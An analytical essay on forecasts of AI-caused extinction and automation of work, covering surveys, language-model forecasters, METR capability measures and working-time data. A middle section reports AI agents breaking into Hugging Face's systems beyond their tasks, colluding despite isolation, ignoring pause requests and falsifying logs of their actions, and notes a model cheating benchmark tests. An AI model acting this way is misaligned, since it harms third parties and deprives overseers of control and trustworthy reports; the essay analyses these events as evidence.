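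Even the AI researchers gave inconsistent answers. In 2023, some of them were asked a version of the extinction question that named a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the 5% for the general question, although losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. A specific story may seem more likely because it is easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance, according to the survey as quoted by IFLScience. On a separate question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for people, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance.

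Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a broader objection, that framing questions around extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Asking about extinction invites people to treat it as a real possibility, and someone who had never considered it might give 5% out of politeness. But researchers could answer 0%, and some did, and a survey has to ask about extinction to measure opinion about it.

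Conditions are easy to drop when repeating a result. LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century if progress is rapid, and 5% without that assumption, so reporting the 10% alone would misstate the finding. The institute's own *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* makes a similar mistake when it attributes to Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction, although he spoke of things going "really, really badly".

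LEAP's early reports also incorrectly presented the experts' answers as the probability of each scenario. The question had asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario best matched reality. titotal pointed out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose one expert sees a 25% chance of progress so fast that everybody on the panel will call it rapid. Another is certain that progress will be borderline and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. Both should answer 25%, though they expect very different things.

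titotal thinks that many respondents probably misread the question. The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* records. It maintained that its main findings were unaffected. The error doesn't change the 2026 risk estimates within each scenario, because those simply assume that the scenario has happened. It does make it harder to say how much weight each of them deserves.

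### Who answers

About 90% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Christiano considered how much this could matter in a discussion of the 2023 results, under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, and 40% of respondents held that view, the true share among all researchers would be only about 20%. He thought an effect this large was implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI and did not mention danger.

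The same correction would reduce the 51% in the 2024 edition to about 26%. The median would then fall well below 10%, but a quarter of the field would still see a substantial chance of catastrophe.

Other biases could work in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Such optimists might expect powerful systems sooner and so fear them more, or they might dismiss the dangers. The 2024 survey probably also included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Those employees know the newest systems best, but their jobs and the value of their shares depend on those systems.

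The effect of selection is clearest among people who sought out the subject. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A month later, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer among 89 audience members rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range after it.

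The question came from AI Impacts, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the study. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten experts are too few to prove much, but the results show that an hour of discussion can change a newcomer's estimate substantially.

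### Language models as forecasters

Two projects in 2026 asked large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the first, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in September. It takes the median forecast of the four models that score highest on a combined index of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

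On 10 September 2026 AIRO put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2030 figure is close to the 0.3% from LEAP's human experts, but the later ones are two to three times as high as the experts' 2% and 5%. The models also gave a higher chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050, at 8.5% compared with the experts' 4.2%.

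The institute argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because a model matched the superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. But ForecastBench can only score questions whose answers become known. Skill at predicting elections or prices a few months ahead may not carry over to a disaster that has never happened, and that doubt applies to human superforecasters too.

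AIRO's median also combines only four forecasts, all from models made by two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. For 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median of 6% is the average of the other two, so each of those must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%.

Kauk's November 2026 study used many more models but a simpler method. He put AI Impacts' extinction question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at each available setting and without web access. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers' 0% to 70%. In 88% of their answers, the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely of four listed causes.

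The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive. Kauk uses price as a rough measure of ability, so the rise may reflect more capable models identifying dangers that weaker ones miss. The more expensive models may also have absorbed more of what people have written about AI risk, or their developers may have trained them differently. Giving a model more time to reason barely changed its best estimate but raised the upper end of the range it gave as plausible.

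These answers don't amount to 241 new expert opinions, because developers train language models on overlapping collections of human writing, which include earlier surveys and the forecasts of people such as Hinton. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters appear in 18% of the models' explanations. Companies also use similar methods for the later training that shapes the opinions a model expresses. The models' 10% equals the median of the newest survey of researchers. At least half of the models came out before AI Impacts published that survey, so those models can't have got the number from it, though they could have learned it from older writing.

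Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information correlated opinions contain. If the errors of any two of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, then

effective number of independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models provide about as much information as two independent opinions, and with a correlation of 0.1, fewer than ten. Nobody can measure the true correlation on a question with no known answer, but shared training makes a low one unlikely. Human experts read the same books and work for the same employers, so they have the same problem to a lesser degree.

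### Economists on the future of work

AI Impacts also asks researchers in its survey when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they see an even chance of this moved from 2061 in the 2016 edition to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when researchers were asked in 2024 when it would be possible to automate every *occupation*, the answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task could do every job, and the two dates should be close together. The organisers don't know why they are 56 years apart. Neither date is a forecast of when people will stop working.

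*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on work. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished. The economists who finished were younger, less often cited and more likely to be European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to forecasts from underrepresented experience levels and regions.

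Karger and colleagues used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. The rapid one includes robots that can help in any home or factory and AI systems that can do years of research in months or days. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of matching reality best, the superforecasters gave it 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%.

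The main question about work concerned the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in the United States at the start of 2025. These are the median forecasts for 2050:

| Group | No scenario assumed | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI experts | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 60% | 57.7% |

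In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expected almost the same decline in participation as the economists, so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the economists' forecast. Part of the decline would happen anyway because the population is ageing, and the economists expected participation of 59.2% even in the slow scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of about 10 million jobs, roughly half of the fall from 62% to 55%, to AI. American participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

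Individual economists were much less certain than the medians suggest. Each gave a 10th percentile, a value they thought participation had a one-in-ten chance of falling below. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median of these was 45.5% for 2050 in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues also combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution, which accounts for their disagreement. Its 10th percentile was 44.8%, and the chance of participation being below 45% was about one in seven. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of the rapid scenario gives about a 2% chance that both happen. Nearly half of American adults might still be in the labour force in that case.

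The growth forecasts are also far below those in models of full automation. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected output to grow by 3.5% a year around 2050, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output grows by 18%. At the economists' rate, output would slightly more than double by 2050. If pay kept up with output, a 34-hour week would fall to about 29 hours under Boppart and Krusell's rule.

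The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. A few thought the rapid scenario could lead to a world without work or social collapse.

Karger and colleagues found that the economists' disagreement about 2050 came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how soon it would arrive. This conflicts with O'Neill and colleagues' review, which says forecasts differ mostly because economists and AI researchers disagree about whether AGI is coming. The reason may be that the rapid scenario leaves some tasks to people, so economists can accept it and still disagree about whether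 those tasks would keep most people in work.

A lower participation rate also doesn't necessarily mean more leisure, since people leave the labour force when they give up looking for a job as well as when they retire comfortably. The other forecasts suggest that the gains would be unevenly shared. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the richest 10% of American households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, up from about 71% in 2023. Only 37.4% of the economists supported a universal basic income, compared with 47.9% of the public. The economists predicted that it would lower participation by two percentage points.

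An October 2026 Financial Times survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States had similarly moderate results. *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, reports that 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries over the next ten years. The economists did not expect mass unemployment. Ten years is also the early end of Musk's range for when work will become optional. Because the survey asked for general opinions, it gives no probability of widespread unemployment or voluntary leisure.

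### The two sets of answers compared

Even when they assume rapid AI progress, typical respondents don't expect AI to end humanity or end work. Under that assumption, the median LEAP expert gives a 10% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median economist expects more than half of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. The two groups are different, but the Forecasting Research Institute helped write both sets of questions and used similar scenarios.

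Apart from the tournament's direct question about extinction, the questions concern outcomes well short of the end of humanity or the end of work. A disaster that killed 10% of people would leave more than seven billion alive, and a participation rate of 45% would be a long way from the end of work. Neither study included a question about a lasting state in which people everywhere live well without needing a job, so forecasters can't get a probability of permanent leisure from them.

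The AI in the rapid scenario is also less capable than what the boldest forecasters have in mind. Musk predicts machines that do everything better than people, and Soares fears a superintelligence that nobody can control. The scenario's AI can do most tasks by 2030, and the scenario doesn't specify what AI can do in 2040. Soares could accept the experts' 1% for 2030 and still expect superintelligence to kill everyone a few years later. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until machines do about 80% of tasks and then collapse. An economist could therefore expect high participation in the rapid scenario and a steep fall once machines took over the remaining work.

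AI researchers and economists also seem to be imagining different futures. The researchers give even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042, yet the economists expect 58% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050. Both could be right if employers, customers and governments adopted the machines very slowly. Otherwise, either the researchers overestimate the technology or the economists underestimate its effects.

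## What the behaviour of AI systems shows

Tests of existing AI systems can narrow that disagreement, because they show what machines can already do. Both forecasts depend on capability continuing to grow fast. The extinction forecast also depends on AI systems acting against people's wishes. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's systems broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to.

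### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

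P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. How long the system can run unattended is a separate matter.

GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, about 3 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May. Over this period the horizon doubled roughly every four months.

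By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Even the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting faults in the tests, more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but METR endorsed none of these figures.

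On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI systems can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The systems did worse on tasks that require judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Even so, METR rated the newest systems' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

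The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI and combines results from many tests into one score. The score has no natural unit, so its pace is more informative than its level. Epoch puts the pace at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch's pace and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The agreement with METR is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule comes from the models that METR tested.

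### What the tests leave out

A 50% success rate is a low bar, as Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that makes *b* equal to 1, and the curve then predicts 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten minutes is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more short tasks to measure. But an employer who wants an AI system to run the payroll unsupervised would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

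Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will bring disaster or free people from work, because the tasks are too artificial. A program has to be able to score them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of somebody's job, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that the systems are improving, because records of real work also show improvement.

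Some of those records come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports on the company's agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the share of OpenAI's research tasks that the agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents finished the longer tasks more often than they had finished the shorter ones in March. Better models might not explain all of the gain, because staff may have changed which tasks they hand over.

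Agents at OpenAI and Google still handle much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and 9 minutes at Google. A projection from benchmark scores gives a length 33 times OpenAI's figure. Closing that gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the gap has been widening.

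The forecasts with the shortest timelines depend on AI speeding up its own development. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks to look for signs of this. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

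Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR saw confidential data that the economists did not, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led work on a well-known 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. METR's finding makes his date more plausible, but a doubled pace on tasks with checkable answers is still far short of AI that does research without people.

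### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent whose owner it couldn't identify. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards.

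OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some private data, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' conduct separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own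 actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed. They kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

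Both companies confirm that the break-in happened, but the explanation of why depends on material that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, sorted through the transcripts with AI tools that were often unreliable, and did not check OpenAI's own report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report came out the same day as theirs. OpenAI could redact their findings, but Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the redactions they mark in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

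Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the messages meant.

Other laboratories have had breaches too. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* puts the year's total at hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia, breached by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The total does not show how serious each breach was.

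### Help for novices in a biology laboratory

A pandemic is one of the few plausible ways to kill most of humanity, so it matters whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from language models and the others with only the internet. Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

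Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubles a novice's chance of success. But it is evidence against the idea that the models of the time turned beginners into competent virologists.

Those models date from mid-2025. METR's time horizon for software tasks has doubled about four times since then, although skill with software may not carry over to laboratory work. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that biological risks remain more uncertain than cyberattacks because researchers publish less about them. The trial tested AI as a helper to people, so it has little bearing on what a system might do on its own.

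### How far an observation should move a forecast

The standard tool for weighing such evidence is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the argument is right) / P(observation, if the argument is wrong).

A forecaster multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get their new odds. If the observation was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change, however frightening the observation is.

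The extinction argument here is the claim that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives that claim a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster thinks that something like the Hugging Face break-in had an 80% chance of happening by now if the argument is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. By those estimates such an event is twice as likely if the argument is right, so the odds double to 2 to 9 and the probability rises to about 18%.

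Most disagreement about the incident is over the second of those percentages. A forecaster who would have expected such break-ins even if the argument was wrong might put it at 70%, which raises the probability only to 11%. Another who thought them very unlikely unless the argument was right might put it at 10%, which raises the probability to 47%.

People who treat the incident as early confirmation have a good case for a low figure. Bostrom predicted in his thesis of instrumental convergence that capable systems would seek access and resources. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, though nobody had programmed them to. The attack's pointlessness also fits the prediction, since the worry was always about machines that pursue a badly chosen target past the point where any person would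 stop. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

On the other reading, this was an ordinary security failure. OpenAI had told the agents to break into software, reduced their safeguards and set them problems with no known solution. OpenAI points out that AI systems have exploited faulty scoring rules for at least a decade. The agents also got in each other's way, ignoring requests to pause. Hugging Face contained the attack and nobody died. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

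Each reading is right about a different part of the extinction argument. The incident is substantial evidence that current training can produce agents that knowingly exceed their instructions, and anyone who doubted this should change their mind. It is hardly any evidence about whether a superintelligence would leave survivors, because a system that would spare humanity could have attacked Hugging Face to pass a test just as easily as one that would destroy it. The likelihood ratio for that last step is therefore close to 1, and a forecaster who mainly doubted that a superintelligence would kill everyone has little reason to change their forecast.

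Multiplying by 2 again for every further breach would also be a mistake. The laboratories train their models in similar ways and test them under similar conditions, so after the first breach a second was likely whether or not the argument is right. Three breaches with a ratio of 2 each would raise the 10% to 47% if they were independent, but to a much lower figure if they share a cause.

Evidence about speed affects a different number, the probability that superintelligence arrives by the deadline. If METR's findings persuaded someone to raise that from 30% to 60%, and they still thought superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, their probability of extinction would rise from 3% to 6%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate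 all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, barely changed his views because he had already expected the result.

### What robots would have to show

This evidence does little to support the forecast of permanent leisure, which requires machines to do physical work too. METR's tasks are all done on a computer, and METR warns that its horizons describe what a newcomer with little background could do.

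A comparable measure for robots would record the longest physical job they can finish in unfamiliar places, such as cleaning a stranger's kitchen or repairing the plumbing in an old house. A 50% success rate would be useless for lifting a frail patient out of bed. Errors also accumulate over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job only 61% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, the robot must get each step right 99.9% of the time.

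The robots would have to be cheap as well. A robot that cost $60,000 and worked 4,000 hours a year for three years would cost $5 an hour before power and repairs, far below most wages in rich countries. But if a person has to watch each robot, the employer still pays a full wage for every hour of work. The number of robots one person can supervise would therefore be better evidence about the end of work than any demonstration video.

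To support Musk's forecast, these results would have to hold across nearly all physical jobs. Robots that ran every warehouse but couldn't care for the old or maintain a sewer would change which jobs people have. They would support the forecast only if they kept taking over the remaining jobs, year after year, at a price ordinary employers could pay.

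## What data on working time show

No robot can yet do most physical jobs, but many office workers already use AI. If AI is starting to create leisure, their working hours should be falling.

### How much time workers say they save

The European Central Bank (ECB) surveys about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries. In 2026, 52% of the workers surveyed used AI on the job, twice the share in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*. The median user reported saving three hours a week, or about 7.7% of median working time. Since 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it, the ECB's economists put the saving across the economy at about 3.8% of working hours (0.488 × 7.7). The average saving could be higher, because this calculation uses the median and a few people save far more. Workers who use AI to write or debug code report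 saving almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers use it that way.

Time savings in the United States are just as uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) analysed a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults, 20,275 of whom were employed. Of these workers, 33% said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% reported saving at least an hour, compared with 20% of those who had only finished high school. The respondents came from online panels, not a random sample. Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population, but people who fill in online surveys may still use AI more than other people do.

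Eight hours is a full working day, so that 9% could in principle take every Friday off. If AI were giving anyone a four-day week, it would probably be them, but the survey's figures are for time saved on tasks and do not show how many hours anyone worked.

Two other surveys give an average for all workers, including those who don't use AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes a quarterly online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers for the country's central bank. They asked each person how AI had changed the time they needed for specific tasks, which is easier to judge than a weekly total.

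| Workers surveyed | Use AI at work | Hours saved, all workers | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2026 | 52% | 3.8% | 91 minutes |
| United States, second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% in the past week | 2.2% | 53 minutes |
| South Korea, May and June 2025 | 37.4% in the past week | 1.4% | 34 minutes |

The American figure was 1.6% in late 2024, so it has grown by about 20% a year. At that rate, it would reach about 14% of working hours by 2036, near the early end of Musk's range of 10 to 20 years. Even if workers took all of that as free time, a 34-hour week would only fall to about 29 hours. AI agents that complete whole assignments could speed up this growth, but it would have to be vastly faster to make work optional within Musk's range.

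### Where the saved time goes

Someone who uses AI to write a report in one hour instead of three has saved two hours, even if they leave the office at the usual time. They also have to guess how long the report would have taken without AI, and such guesses can be badly wrong. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

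Even when AI does save time, workers may produce more instead of working shorter hours. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, imagines a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. She could stop at lunchtime, but each further hour now earns five times as much, which gives her a reason to keep working (the substitution effect). An employee on a fixed salary has less reason to continue, but the employer may ask for more. In the Northeastern survey, 66% of workers at workplaces where almost everyone uses AI said their employer had come to expect more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

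AI also creates work. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, including software development, accounting and teaching. Among chatbot users whose employers actively promoted the tools, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what a chatbot had written. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI.

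Asked what they did with the time they saved, 85% of the Danish users said they spent it on other tasks in their job, and about 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had speeded up. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. (They could give more than one answer.)

The Korean workers took some of the gain as leisure. Among those who had used AI in the past week, working time fell by 3.8%, and the share of the working day spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Suh and Oh also asked workers to compare their output with their output before using AI, and found almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and extra output. They conclude that workers mainly take the gains as leisure on the job. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both numbers are self-reported and errors in them push a correlation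 towards zero. The extra leisure also appears to account for less than half of the time that users saved.

This is the closest any of these surveys comes to finding leisure, and the leisure is limited. A clerk who finishes half an hour early and reads the news at her desk has an easier day, and the Korean workers who saved time did report greater job satisfaction. But she can't spend that half hour with her children, and she may lose it once her manager notices.

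Some paid work may also become unpaid work at home. Coyle (2026), in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, gives the example of a British lawyer who might charge £12,000 to settle a dead parent's estate. A chatbot can increasingly do much of that paperwork for free, but someone in the family then has to spend time using it. Official statistics would record less paid work and miss the unpaid work that replaced part of it.

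### What payroll records and diaries show

Administrative records are a better test of whether AI shortens the working week than surveys that ask people to remember or estimate their hours. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish registers of every worker's monthly hours and earnings. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that already existed between the two groups. That mattered because users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT's release.

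By December 2024, chatbots had not measurably changed hours or earnings, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Taking an hour a day as free time would have cut a 40-hour week by more than a tenth, so these users clearly did not reduce their recorded hours by the time they said they saved.

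The registers would not show a change if an employee took longer lunches but recorded the usual hours, so the Danish result is compatible with the Korean one. The Danish data also end before AI agents came into wide use, and two years may be too short for employers to renegotiate working time. They are still the most reliable evidence available for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, report that AI lengthens the working week. They analysed about 124,000 diaries from 2004 to 2023 from the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, being in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, rather than a quarter of the way up,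 was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. People in the more exposed occupations also spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI can lengthen working hours by making each hour of work more valuable, which encourages people to work longer, and by making employees easier to monitor. When offices closed in 2020, hours rose more in jobs where AI monitoring was more applicable. The increase was also larger where a few employers dominated the local job market, which fits the idea that workers with little bargaining power can't turn higher productivity into free time.

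The direction of the effect is plausible, but 3.75 hours is hard to believe. The study measures exposure to AI rather than actual use, and it has only about one year of diaries from after ChatGPT's release. Even in autumn 2024, Americans used AI in just 4.1% of their working hours, according to The FRED Blog, so AI could hardly have lengthened an exposed worker's week by almost a tenth in 2023. Something else may have lengthened office workers' hours after the pandemic. In Denmark, the 11 exposed occupations accounted for about 20% of all hours worked both before and after ChatGPT's release.

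AI can also make work more intense without making it longer. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing a technology company with 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts in a university interview that people took on tasks that used to belong to colleagues, kept several AI processes running at once, and sent prompts during lunch or in the evening, though nobody had ordered them to. Many enjoyed it at the time but later described feeling stretched. A study of one enthusiastic technology company can't show how common this is, and Ye describes no comparison group or measured hours.

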